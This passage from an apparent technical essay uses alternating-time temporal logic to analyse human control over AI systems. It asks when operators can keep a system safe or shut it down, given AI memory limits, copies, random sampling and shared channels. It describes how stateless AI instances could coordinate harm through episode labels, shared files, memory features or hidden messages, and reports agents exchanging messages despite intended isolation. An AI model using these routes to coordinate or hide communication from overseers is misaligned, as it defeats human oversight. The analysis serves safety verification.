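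For objective ability, the first law fails with or without recall. Suppose a second person puts the duck in one of the two cells and the man has no way to look. Once the duck is in place, one of his two shots would hit it, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is objectively true. Before then, no single strategy would hit it in either cell it might end up in. With memoryless strategies, the law also fails in the two-episode model, where the human never has a choice. At q1, the AI can play x to reach q2, where "always y" leads to *bad*, but no single memoryless strategy reaches *bad* from q1. This contradicts Bulling and Jamroga's claim that the counterexample needs a second agent if strategies are memoryless.

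The second law says that if something can happen, all agents together can make it happen. With Agt for the set of all agents, its version for safety is

¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F¬p → ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩Gp

The left side means that p is always true on at least one path. The law holds under iR for objective ability. When the coalition includes every agent, a joint strategy produces exactly one path, and any path can be produced by giving each agent a list of actions. An agent with perfect recall always knows how many steps have passed, so it can follow its list regardless of what it observes.

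A memoryless agent cannot do this. In the invoice example, the AI is the only agent, and the path q0, q1, q1, … is safe, but no memoryless strategy follows it. The corresponding law for reachability fails in the two-episode model, where a path to *bad* exists but the AI and the human together cannot force it without memory. So if a log shows that a team of humans and AIs once completed a task, a team with perfect recall can do so again from the same starting state, but a team without memory may be unable to.

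The second law fails for subjective ability even with recall, because the strategy also has to work from other states that look the same to the agent as the actual one.

| Law | Ir and IR | ir, objective | iR, objective | ir, subjective | iR, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opening move and a follow-up plan make one plan | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| If a path exists, all agents together can force it | holds | fails | holds | fails | fails |

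### Which laws carry over

Bulling and Jamroga also compare the complete sets of valid formulas. Let Val(S) be the set of formulas that are valid under semantics S. For plain ATL, they prove that

Val(Ir) = Val(IR) and Val(ir) ⊊ Val(iR),

where ⊊ means that the second set contains the first and is larger. The inclusion for imperfect information holds for objective and subjective ability separately, and also in ATL*. In ATL*, Val(Ir) is also strictly smaller than Val(IR). One law that separates them is

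⟨⟨a⟩⟩F((p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F r) ∨ (r ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p)) → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F p ∧ F r)

A counterexample under Ir is a robot that can clean a room or deliver a package. It can do one task and then adopt a new strategy for the other, but no single memoryless strategy does both.

Every law about memoryless agents is therefore also a law about agents with perfect recall, but a law about agents with perfect recall can fail for memoryless agents. The proof uses the tree unfolding from the previous section. If a law had a counterexample with perfect recall, unfolding that game would give a counterexample with memoryless agents. The unfolding is usually infinite, so the inclusions depend on allowing models with infinitely many states.

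Laws also carry over from imperfect to perfect information, because perfect information is the special case in which no agent confuses two states. In plain ATL, what agents can see affects the laws more than what they remember, since recall changes nothing once information is perfect. In ATL*, neither factor dominates, because some laws hold for memoryless agents with perfect information but fail for agents with recall and imperfect information, while the reverse is true of others.

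These inclusions apply to general laws, not to verdicts about a particular system. Bulling and Jamroga point out that a formula that simply attributes an ability to a coalition, or denies it one, is almost never valid. Valid formulas typically connect abilities, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp → ⟨⟨A∪B⟩⟩Fp, which means that a coalition that can eventually bring about p can still do so after gaining members. "The AI cannot cause harm" is true under ir at the start of the two-episode model, but it is not a law, and it is false there under iR. An analyst who moves from ir to iR can keep using any general law valid under ir, but has to check each verdict again.

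### How the control statements change

The rule that more memory can add abilities but not remove them extends to many nested formulas. Najib calls a formula *positive* if each of its strategic operators is under an even number of negations, and shows that a positive formula that is true without memory stays true when agents have memory. His models have perfect information, but the same argument works for imperfect information. If every strategic operator is under an odd number of negations, adding memory can only change the formula from true to false. If a formula has operators of both kinds, adding memory can change it in either direction.

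The requirement that the humans can always shut the system down, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off, is positive, so memory can only help make it true. In the shutdown game, memory doesn't help under subjective ability, because the standard semantics restarts the operator's memory at the blank display.

Now suppose that, as in the shooting gallery, the human operator can call up the status display again as often as needed, but only for one step at a time. With recall, an operator at a blank display can call up the status, remember which machine is running and cut its power. This works even if the operator's memory has just restarted, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is true under iR. It is still false under ir, because a fixed rule for the blank display either cuts the same machine every time or calls up the status forever. If the display stayed on once called up, the formula would be true under ir as well. The designer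 can therefore require a display that stays on instead of assuming that the operator has recall.

The table lists the possible changes in truth value between ir and iR under the standard semantics. In the statements about what humans can do, the AI is an opponent, so only the humans' memory matters.

| Statement | Formula | From ir to iR | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The humans can switch the system off at the next step | ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off | no change | |
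| The AI can cause harm | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad | false to true | The AI has to act differently at moments that look the same to it |
| The AI cannot cause harm | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad | true to false | The AI has to act differently at moments that look the same to it |
| The humans can keep the system safe | ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G safe | false to true | For example, the humans have to do something exactly once, and the system looks the same before and after |
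| The humans can always still shut the system down | ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off | false to true | The humans can look up what they need for the shutdown, but it disappears before they can act on it |
| The AI cannot take away the humans' ability to shut it down | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off | either direction | Memory may help the AI to remove the ability, or help the humans to have it |
| Humans and AI together can finish a task | ⟨⟨h,a⟩⟩F done | false to true | A member of the team has to act differently at moments that look the same to that member |
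| Humans and AI together can keep serving two aims | ⟨⟨h,a⟩⟩(GF p ∧ GF r) | false to true, even with perfect information | The team has to act differently on different visits to the same state |

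## Whether the AI is inside or outside the coalition

A developer can express human control over an AI in two ways. The formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad means that the AI cannot force harm, and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad means that the human can keep the system safe whatever the AI does. The second formula implies the first under all four semantics. If the human could guarantee safety while the AI could guarantee harm, a play in which both followed their strategies would have to both avoid and reach *bad*.

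The converse can fail. With a stateless AI, the converse can fail even when the human has no decision to make, because the AI is limited to memoryless strategies only in formulas that name it inside ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩.

### Memory limits apply only to the coalition

Under the standard convention, as Najib describes it, memoryless semantics restricts the strategies of the named coalition and leaves its opponents free to use memory. He adds that restricting the opponents as well can change whether a formula is true, since they may need memory to defeat the coalition. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) follow the same convention under imperfect information to verify that a rocket stays clear of hazardous landing zones. The opponents can use any strategy, even when the coalition has to use uniform memoryless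 strategies.

The convention follows from the definition of the outcome set, which contains every path the coalition's strategy allows. After each step, the opponents can pick whichever action continues the path. They don't have to act the same way in states they can't tell apart, or on two visits to the same state.

In the two-episode model, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is true under ir because neither "always x" nor "always y" leads from s to *bad*, but ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad is false. The human's only strategy is to wait, which rules out no transitions. Its outcome set therefore contains the paths that these two policies produce and also s, q1, q2, bad, on which the AI plays x and then y. A stateless AI that is reset before both q1 and q2 cannot produce that last path, but the outcome set still includes it. Since the human has only one strategy, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad is false under ir, iR, Ir and IR, and evidence that the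 AI forgets cannot change this.

When the coalition includes both the human and the AI, as in ⟨⟨h,a⟩⟩G ¬bad, the AI's memory limits matter again. This formula is true in the two-episode model, but it assumes that the AI cooperates, so it is no use for an untrusted AI.

An opponent with perfect recall can produce any path in the outcome set, because it can follow a fixed list of actions. The convention therefore doesn't exaggerate what an AI that never forgets can do. Knowing only that the AI's memory is finite doesn't help the human. Najib proves, for perfect information, that a coalition with finite memory can achieve the same things against finite-memory opponents as against opponents with perfect recall. If some play defeats the coalition, then so does one that ends in a repeating loop, which opponents with finite memory can produce. The human can gain only from a specific limit on what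 the AI remembers.

The convention is cautious for claims about what humans can do. Giving opponents more strategies can make a positive formula false but never true, so a proof of ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad holds whatever the AI sees or remembers. The convention can also produce false alarms, as in the two-episode model, where the formula is false only because the opponent is allowed strategies that the AI cannot carry out.

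### A gap that has nothing to do with memory

One of the two claims can also be true while the other is false because agents move simultaneously, as in the matching game of Alur and colleagues. Suppose that in a one-round game the AI attacks one of two servers while the human guards one of them, and *bad* becomes true if the AI attacks the unguarded server. The AI cannot force *bad*, because the human may guard the server it attacks. The human cannot prevent *bad* either, because the AI may attack the other server. Both results hold even if the agents have perfect information and perfect recall, since there is nothing to remember in a single round.

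Such a gap comes from the order in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ quantifies over strategies. The coalition must commit to its whole strategy first, and that strategy must succeed against every response. Najib notes that seeing the coalition's current move before replying wouldn't help the opponents, because they can already work it out from the coalition's strategy and the history. In the server game, whichever agent the formula names is therefore at a disadvantage.

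This cannot explain the two-episode model, where the human has only one action and so reveals nothing by committing first. To find out which cause applies, an analyst can limit the AI to its uniform memoryless strategies and check whether some human strategy works against all of them. In the two-episode model, waiting works against all of them. In the server game, no human strategy does, because "attack server 1" and "attack server 2" are both memoryless.

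### Stating control as the AI's inability

The easiest remedy is to use ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad as the safety requirement. This keeps the AI inside the coalition, so its memory limits apply, and existing model checkers for ir can evaluate the formula.

Inability is a weak guarantee, because it means only that for every policy of the AI, at least one possible play avoids harm. Suppose the AI secretly picks one of 1,000 codes, and the operator has one attempt to enter it before something bad happens. Whichever code the AI picks, the operator might enter it, so the AI cannot force *bad*, even though an operator who guesses would almost always fail.

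Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, which is about building programs automatically from specifications. A specification is *strongly realizable* if one system satisfies it in every environment. It is *weakly realizable* if for every environment some system satisfies it, possibly a different system for each environment. With the human as the system and the AI as the environment, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is the weak version. They suggest that a designer may settle for weak realizability when strong realizability is impossible. This is reasonable only if somebody can find out which environment the system is in.

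If the humans follow a fixed procedure, a modeller can strengthen the claim by deleting every transition in which they do something else. If the AI is then the only agent with a choice, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad means that no policy available to the AI leads to harm under that procedure. In the example with the codes, the procedure "enter code 1" fails this check because the AI can pick code 2. In the two-episode model, the procedure "wait" passes.

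### Separate strategy classes for the AI and the human

We can also keep ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad and limit the strategies available to the opponents. Najib defines truth relative to two classes of strategies, κ for the coalition and λ for its opponents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true under (κ, λ) if A has a joint strategy in κ that makes γ hold on the resulting play whichever strategy in λ the opponents use. In his version of the standard memoryless semantics, κ contains the memoryless strategies and λ contains the perfect-recall strategies.

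His definition assumes perfect information, so even a memoryless AI can tell q1 from q2 and reach *bad*. Using the two parameters for a stateless AI therefore requires an extension in which λ contains only uniform memoryless strategies. *ATLsc with partial observation* (2015) provides a precedent by defining separate sets of unrestricted strategies, strategies compatible with what the agents observe, and compatible strategies that are also memoryless.

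With this λ, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad is true at s in the two-episode model, because pairing "wait" with each of the AI's policies gives two paths, and both avoid *bad*. This holds only if the AI's policy is deterministic, since an AI that randomises anew in each episode could play x and then y.

The same idea applies when memory is limited to a fixed number of states. Kupferman and colleagues call a specification (n, m)-realizable if some system with n states satisfies it against every environment with m states. For example, an environment with one state always produces the same input, so a system can satisfy "if p holds now, p holds always" even though it does not control p. The human in the two-episode model benefits in the same way, because an AI that answers x at q1 also answers x at q2.

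One drawback is that checking becomes harder. Under the standard convention, a program fixes the coalition's strategy and inspects all remaining paths together. Now it must consider each of the AI's policies separately, because a path is a possible outcome only if a single policy produces all of it. The task is still finite, because a finite game has only finitely many memoryless strategies, as *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* (2013) observes.

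*Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2020) studies games between a player who sees and remembers everything and an opponent with partial information and no memory. Deciding whether the memoryless player can force its goal is NP-complete, while deciding whether the other player can is PSPACE-complete. If the AI is the memoryless player, it is therefore probably harder to establish what the human can do than what the AI can do. Kupferman and colleagues show that when the system and its environment both have bounded memory, the problem is Σ2P-complete for specifications given as a certain kind of automaton. Solving it essentially means guessing a strategy for the system and then searching for an environment that defeats it.

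The reason for limiting the opponent also needs care. Raju and colleagues consider a robot that shares a workspace with a person, who has their own goals and isn't trying to obstruct it. An untrusted AI may well be trying to cause harm, so the limit on its strategies has to come from the resets and from what it can observe, not from its intentions.

Nested formulas cause a further problem because each strategic operator quantifies over all the AI's policies again. At q2, the policy "always y" leads straight to *bad*, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad is false there under objective ability. The human therefore appears to lose control if the AI plays x at q1, even though an AI with that policy will also play x at q2. This means ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad is no longer equivalent to the present state being safe and the human having a move that preserves the same ability. Model checkers that rely on this equivalence would return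 wrong results.

A gap can remain even if the agents take turns. In an example from Kupferman and colleagues, a system has to announce at every step what its environment will do next. If the environment has only one state, the right announcement is either "always p" or "never p". Each of these two environments has a system that succeeds against it, but no system succeeds against both, because a system has to make its first announcement before it has seen anything. The specification is therefore weakly but not strongly realizable against one-state environments. In their setting, weak and strong realizability coincide when both sides have unlimited memory, but they prove that for every bound k on the environment's memory, the two differ for some specification.

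### Fixing the policy in a hidden first move

A modeller can obtain the same limit on the AI without changing the semantics, by making the AI choose its whole policy before play begins:

1. In a new opening state, the AI picks a policy f, which assigns one available action to each of its observations. Nobody else has a choice.
2. From then on, each state is a pair (q, f). The AI has only a dummy action, and play moves as if the AI had taken the action that f assigns to its observation at q.
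3. The other agents see of (q, f) only what they saw of q.
4. The same propositions hold at (q, f) as at q, and *bad* is false in the opening state.

In the two-episode model, every path from the opening state now follows a single policy, so none reaches *bad*. ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad is therefore true under the standard outcome set, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false.

Both verdicts remain the same under ir and iR because the AI's only real decision comes at the beginning, when it has nothing to remember. The modeller can therefore combine a human with perfect recall and an AI with none by checking the new game under iR.

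The policy also stays fixed across nested operators. A pair consisting of q2 and a policy that assigns y to a fresh episode never arises in play, because that policy would have stopped the system at q1. If the modeller keeps only the pairs that can arise, the human no longer loses the ability to keep the system safe at q2.

The first move must be hidden from the human. In the server game, a human who saw the AI's policy could guard the server it would attack, and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad would wrongly be true. So even a human who otherwise sees the whole system must have imperfect information in the new game, and the fast marking procedure for perfect information no longer applies. The extra move also delays the rest of the game by one step, so a goal such as X off needs a second X.

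The main drawback is the number of policies, which can be as high as |actions| to the power |observations|. The AI in the two-episode model has two actions and four observations, so it has 2⁴ = 16 policies. Pairing these with the five states and adding the opening state gives at most 81 states. With three actions and ten observations, there are 59,049 policies.

For claims about the human, it is enough to record the AI's choices as they occur. The first time the AI meets an observation, it may take any available action, which the state stores. The AI must repeat that action whenever the observation recurs. This allows the same paths as choosing a complete policy in advance, because a path fits some memoryless policy exactly when it never contains two different actions on the same observation. The program then does not have to distinguish policies that differ only on observations that play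 does not reach.

### What a human can learn by watching

If the AI can change its behaviour at any time, the human can't use its past behaviour to predict what it will do next. But if it follows a fixed memoryless policy, each response shows the human how it will always respond to that observation.

Suppose the server game begins with a harmless rehearsal in which the AI and the human each choose a server and the human sees the AI's choice. They then play the real round, which looks the same to the AI. Under the standard convention, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad is still false, because the AI may switch servers. If the AI is memoryless, it attacks the same server both times, so a human who remembers the rehearsal can guard that server.

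| ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬bad | The human forgets the rehearsal | The human remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is memoryless | false | true |
| The AI has perfect recall | false | false |

The human needs only one bit of memory for the plan, but the AI could defeat it with one bit of its own, or with anything in its prompt that distinguished the rehearsal from the real round. So the benefit depends on the same assumption as simulation tests, that the AI cannot tell a test from deployment.

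*Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) gives an example with a longer learning phase. A robot has to spend two steps in a row at one of three charging stations without colliding with a person, who is modelled as a machine with a few memory states. If the person can always move into the robot's lane, the robot can never charge. But a person with three states can block at most two lanes, because the machine needs one state to return to its starting position and another for each lane it blocks. The robot can then find the free lane by watching. A fourth state would let the person block all three lanes.

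The controller works through the possible machines one by one. It acts as if the current candidate were correct until the environment does something inconsistent with it, then moves on to the next. It needs memory at most polynomial in the number of the environment's states.

Watching the AI is useful only if the human can recover from early mistakes. In the server game without a rehearsal, the human learns the AI's policy from the attack itself, which is too late. Raju and colleagues therefore define a condition, *k-transducer liveness*, under which learning is safe. It holds if the system can still achieve its goal after any history that some k-state environment could have produced. Deciding whether a game satisfies the condition is co-NP-complete, so a SAT solver can search for a counterexample. Without the condition, deciding whether the system can win against every k-state environment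 is PSPACE-hard, because the program also has to work out which ways of probing the environment are safe.

Kupferman and colleagues identify goals for which early mistakes never matter, because a successful play stays successful whatever opening is added to it. For these goals, weak and strong realizability coincide even against bounded environments. In their announcement example, a system that only has to be right from some point on can watch the first input and repeat it forever. "Never reach *bad*" is not such a goal, because an opening that contains *bad* violates it.

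Seeing the AI act at some observations also does not show the human how it will act at others. The PSPACE-hardness proof in the 2020 paper by Raju and colleagues gives the memoryless player an extra "exit" move, which loses if played during an opening stage and wins if played afterwards. If the player does not exit at an observation during the opening stage, it cannot exit there later, because its response to each observation is fixed. After that stage, the other player therefore has to keep play within the observations it has already tested, since the memoryless player may exit and win at any new one.

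Each new observation reveals one more entry of the AI's policy, so the learning has to end. If a game has n states and the AI has c possible observations, a human who sees the whole state and can reach a goal against every memoryless policy can do so within n(c + 1) rounds. For a language model whose observation is its entire context, c is enormous, and an operator will have seen its response to only a tiny fraction of the contexts it could receive.

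## Whether copies are one agent or several, and what they can pass on

So far, one agent a has represented every instance of the AI, although different instances act at q1 and q2. If a modeller instead treats each instance as a separate agent, the AI can reach *bad* without memory.

### One rule for all copies or one rule each

Let a1 be the instance that runs in the first episode and a2 the one that runs in the second. Both have the actions x and y and see exactly what a saw, so neither can tell q1 from q2. Only a1's action affects the next state at q1, and only a2's does at q2. If a1 always plays x and a2 always plays y, the path runs s, q1, q2, bad. So ⟨⟨a1, a2⟩⟩F bad is true at s under ir, while ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false there.

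The verdicts differ because uniformity constrains each agent separately. It requires a1 to choose the same action in states that look alike to a1, but it doesn't connect a1's choices with a2's. Under perfect information, splitting an agent has no such effect. *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (2014) defines a split in models without an observation relation. For every action of the original agent, the new agents have a combination of actions with the same effect, so together they can achieve exactly what the original agent could.

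A joint strategy assigns a rule to each named agent before play starts. The many-agent encoding therefore assumes that the instances have agreed on their roles and that each one knows its own. This is realistic if somebody instructs one instance to plant the component and another to trigger it. If both instances run the same program on the same prompt, only the modeller can tell which is "a1" and which is "a2".

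The extra assumption is that the AI can see which instance it is. Two memoryless rules, one for each instance, are equivalent to a single rule f(i, o), where i is the instance's number and o is its observation. So ⟨⟨a1, a2⟩⟩F bad has the same truth value at s as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad would have if the AI could see i.

Game theorists use both encodings. Berker and colleagues describe the *multiselves* approach, which treats a forgetful player as a team of agents, one for each information set. Since q1 and q2 lie in the same information set, the same agent acts at both, as in the one-agent encoding. *Imperfect-Recall Games* does the reverse, representing a team with limited communication as one forgetful player. For a1 and a2, this player has separate information sets for q1 and q2, so it knows whose turn it is but not what happened on the earlier turn.

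### Requiring copies to act alike

The modeller needs a symmetry constraint to name copies separately without assuming that they have agreed on roles. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) add one to ATL* in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*. The modeller can attach pairs of agents to a strategic operator, and the two agents in each pair must then use the same strategy. A single formula can also compare several paths. In one example, Beutner and Finkbeiner ask whether robots that share a strategy can reach a target as fast as robots that may use different ones.

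The constraint works well for copies that act at the same time. Suppose *bad* becomes true if a1 and a2 attack different servers in the same step. They can force *bad* without the constraint, but with it they apply one strategy to one history, so they always attack the same server.

In the two-episode model, however, the constraint has no effect. Beutner and Finkbeiner assume complete information, and their strategies map the whole history of states to an action, so a shared strategy can prescribe x after the history s, q1 and y after s, q1, q2. Both instances then choose x at q1 and y at q2, and play reaches *bad*. For copies that act one after another, we must also require that a2 sees at q2 what a1 saw at q1. The relation ∼ₐ cannot express this, because it compares two states for a single agent.

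Bouyer, Markey and Vester (2014), in *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation*, compare observations across players. In their games, each player moves in its own copy of one arena and partly observes the others. For every two players, a permutation matches the players around one with those around the other. At a card table, for example, it matches one player's right-hand neighbour with the other's. A joint strategy is symmetric if the players act alike whenever the game looks the same from their positions.

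A symmetric joint strategy fits language models better than a shared function of the global state, because each instance of a model responds to its own context. Two robots at opposite ends of a corridor must always make the same move if they share a strategy in Beutner and Finkbeiner's sense. In a symmetric joint strategy, each robot responds to its own position, so they can walk towards each other.

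Bouyer and colleagues show that a strategy for one player determines the strategies of all the others, so their algorithm for memoryless strategies has to guess only one. We can also guess just one strategy when checking under ir. With d actions, c observations and r copies, there are dᶜ symmetric joint strategies instead of d^(c·r). For a1 and a2 in the two-episode model, this leaves 16 instead of 256, and none of the 16 reaches *bad* from s, so the symmetric many-agent encoding gives the same result as the one-agent encoding.

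The number of copies also matters. Bouyer and colleagues' results are about Nash equilibria, not ATL abilities. With a fixed number of players and bounded memory, an algorithm can decide whether a symmetric equilibrium exists. No algorithm can decide whether a single strategy gives an equilibrium for every number of players, even if the strategy has to be memoryless. In the proof, each player controls one cell of a Turing machine's tape, and the cell's contents are stored in the player's position in the arena, so the strategy doesn't need memory. A developer who doesn't know how many copies will run may therefore face a harder problem than one who does.

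Some extensions of ATL describe identical agents without requiring them to act alike. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) uses models in which all agents have the same available actions and the next state depends only on how many agents take each action. Its formulas can express that at least n controllable agents can achieve a goal against at most m others, which would be useful for asking how many copies of an AI an attack requires. *No big deal* (2012) uses similar symmetries between agents to make ATL models exponentially smaller.

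The agents in these coalitions can still divide the work. De Masellis and Goranko's main example is a fortress whose commander distributes interchangeable soldiers among several entry points. If the soldiers were copies of one program and received the same order, they would all go to the same entry point.

Symmetry can also make copies more dangerous than ATL suggests. Suppose a developer has two instances, a1 and a2, check every risky step, and the step goes ahead only if both approve. In ATL, ⟨⟨a1⟩⟩F bad is then false, because a2 is treated as an opponent that may refuse. But if a2 runs the same program on the same input, it will approve whatever a1 approves. An analyst should therefore put both copies in the coalition and add the symmetry constraint, which allows them to approve together.

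### Dates, counters and identifiers

If copies act the same way on the same input, they can take different roles only when their inputs differ. A label in the prompt can make the inputs differ without giving the AI any memory, but not every label works. The table gives the result under ir when the prompt in each fresh episode contains a label.

| Label in the prompt | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad at s | Reason |
|---|---|---|
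| The date, with both episodes on the same day | false | q1 and q2 still look the same |
| The date, with the episodes on two days fixed in advance | true | x on the first day, y on the second |
| The number of the episode | true | x in episode 1, y in episode 2 |
| A bit that flips at every reset | true | x on one value, y on the other |
| An unpredictable identifier, new for every episode | false | no rule works for every order of identifiers |

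In the last row, the AI can tell q1 from q2 but cannot force *bad*. Suppose the identifiers 17 and 42 can come up in either order. To reach *bad*, the AI must play x on 17 and y on 42 if 17 comes first, and y on 17 and x on 42 if 42 comes first. A memoryless rule fixes one action for each identifier, so no such rule works for both orders. The AI may still reach *bad* by luck, but ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is true only if the AI can guarantee it.

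A date has the same weakness if the AI cannot rely on the schedule. Suppose the human may hold the two episodes on any two of three days. On the middle day, the AI has to play y if an episode has already taken place and x if the other is still to come, and it cannot work out which from the date alone. If the prompt contains the number of the episode, the AI can choose correctly whatever the schedule is.

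Copies that run at the same time see the same date, so they need a different kind of label. In the example where *bad* requires attacks on two different servers, identifiers 1 and 2 are enough, and it doesn't matter which copy gets which because the copies only have to attack different servers. If the two copies can receive any two of three identifiers, the plan fails again, since a rule that chooses between two servers must assign the same server to at least two of the identifiers.

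A label can also replace a large memory. In Vester's waiting game, every round after the first looks the same, so a player who has to wait 1,024 times before acting needs ten bits of memory to tell those rounds apart. A player who sees the round number needs no memory, because the rule "go in round 1,025" is memoryless. The date is a similar counter if it appears in every prompt, so a stateless AI could follow a plan to misbehave from a certain day on.

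Bouyer and colleagues use the same effect to prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an ordinary one. Their construction places the players in disconnected parts of an enlarged arena. A symmetric strategy can then prescribe something different in each part, so symmetry no longer restricts the players. A fixed list of worker names in the prompts would likewise let copies of an AI act differently under the same strategy.

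### What can survive a reset

Some channels, unlike a date, carry information that an earlier instance chose to leave behind. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) counts document stores and tool outputs as part of a model's state only if they enter the generation loop and reproducibly influence the model's output. The same test applies in ATL, where a log that no instance ever reads does not change ∼ₐ.

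| Channel | What it adds to the model |
|---|---|
| A log that the surrounding system writes | A finer observation |
| A file that an instance writes | A shared register for all instances with access to it |
| A memory feature | A private register if only one series of instances uses it, otherwise a shared one |
| A message to another instance | A shared register that the sender writes and the recipient reads |
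| Training on earlier transcripts | A shared register that affects all later instances, but that they cannot write to directly |

A log of the system's hidden state can give the AI more information than perfect recall would, while a file that an instance writes contains only what that instance knew or guessed. Either is enough in the two-episode model, where the first instance plays x, the log or file records that the component is in place, and the second instance reads the record and plays y.

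A file is less secure than the register in the section on counting memory, because other agents may be able to change it. If the human can delete the file before the second episode, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F bad is false, since the AI has to succeed whatever the human does. But the plan still succeeds if the human never looks for such files. An analyst who wants to rely on deletion should fix a procedure that the operators will actually follow, then check the formula with the operators limited to that procedure.

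*Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that a product with a memory feature selects what to put back into later prompts. The AI may therefore write a register value that no later instance reads. A cautious modeller would still assume that later instances can read everything in the store.

How memory is stored may matter for human control. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes memory stored as structured text from memory stored as high-dimensional vectors. An operator can read stored text, so the modeller can include it in the operator's observation. With vectors, the register may have the same number of possible values while the operator learns much less from it.

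According to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), systems typically discard a model's internal activations once inference ends. These activations need a register that survives a reset only if the system keeps them for a later episode.

Training is harder to model because it changes the function that produces the answers. The AI may answer x before training and y afterwards to the same prompt, so the argument that a fixed program cannot play both x and y on the same input applies only while the weights stay the same. We can represent training by adding the version of the weights to the state and letting the AI's rule depend on it. This overstates the AI's power, because the developer chooses the transcripts and the training method, and an earlier instance can influence the new weights only through what it wrote. But if the developer trains on transcripts between the two episodes, it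 would be wrong to leave this influence out.

### Why a shared register gives communication as well as memory

An instance can learn from a private register only what follows from its own past observations, but from a shared register it can also learn what another instance saw. Suppose the human guards one of two servers. Instance a1 sees which server is guarded, and one step later instance a2, which has not seen this, has to attack the unguarded one.

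If the registers are private, ⟨⟨a1, a2⟩⟩F bad is false however large they are. The two cases look the same to a2 throughout, so its register holds the same value and it attacks the same server in both. Perfect recall doesn't help, since a2 has nothing useful to recall. With one shared bit, a1 can write down which server is unguarded and a2 can read it, so the formula is true even under ir.

Perfect recall is therefore no longer a cautious assumption if the modeller names the instances separately and overlooks a channel between them, because it gives each instance everything it has observed itself but not what the others have observed. As with colluding AIs, the modeller can avoid the problem by treating the instances as one agent with perfect recall that sees whatever any of them sees, though this raises more false alarms. What the instances write to a shared register depends only on their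 observations and the strategy, so this agent can reproduce any use they make of it.

In some systems, the set of agents that can read a register can change during play. Belardinelli and colleagues model this by letting agents open and close channels. Each agent controls some variables, and for every variable v and every other agent b, a variable vis(v, b) determines whether b can currently see v. If a1 controls v, it can switch vis(v, a2) on and vis(v, h) off to send a2 a message that the human, h, does not see. Who can read the register then depends on the agents' strategies as well as the design of the system.

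### How stateless deployed systems are

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their basic text interfaces as stateless, but this description applies to a single call. The client program can put material from earlier calls into a new prompt without making the interface stateful.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), on the use of language models for personal advice, agrees that the model processes each call independently. But it says that most counselling applications also have external databases or logs of user profiles, preferences or earlier interactions, so they pass on more than the current conversation. It describes the history of a system's behaviour as spread across datasets, weights, safety policies and deployment practices, which include the training channel.

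*Six misconceptions about large language models* lists "LLMs are stateless and remember nothing" as a misconception, alongside the opposite belief that a model learns from every chat and remembers its users. According to the paper, calling a model stateless means only that its weights stay fixed during ordinary use. This supports the assumption that the same program always processes a given prompt, but not that the prompts at q1 and q2 are the same.

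Developers also have a reason to add memory. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* presents memory systems as a way for language models to "transcend stateless interactions" and learn and adapt over long periods. Memoryless strategies are therefore a poor model of an AI agent that works on a project for weeks, even if every call it makes goes through a stateless interface.

These works describe how people build such systems, but none measures k, the number of different messages one episode can pass to the next, which would determine the verdict. They make k = 1 a doubtful default for a deployed product, but perfect recall is not accurate either, because a product that selects what to put back into the prompt leaves things out. A developer could still achieve k = 1 in a particular deployment by giving every instance the same prompt, no writable storage and no way to reach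 other instances.

The last of these conditions can fail even when the developer intends to enforce it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. Each agent could have been stateless, in the sense of carrying nothing of its own across a reset, because the messages were outside the agents. But a model with a memoryless strategy for each agent and no shared register would have underestimated what they could do together.

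## What random choice gives an agent without memory

Copies of a language model that share no files and exchange no messages can still respond differently to the same prompt, one with x and the next with y. This is because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the service usually draws from these probabilities at random. Strategies in standard ATL are deterministic, so a check under ir leaves out this behaviour.

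### Drawing an action or drawing a policy

A *behavioural* strategy picks an action at random at every decision. A *mixed* strategy picks one complete deterministic policy at random before play starts and follows it throughout. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* defines both for finite machines like Vester's, where a behavioural strategy picks the action at random and a mixed strategy picks only the starting memory value at random.

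The AI has a behavioural strategy if the service samples independently for each instance, and a mixed strategy if all instances share a seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. With a shared seed, instances that receive the same prompt give the same answer in every episode, though an outsider may be unable to predict that answer.

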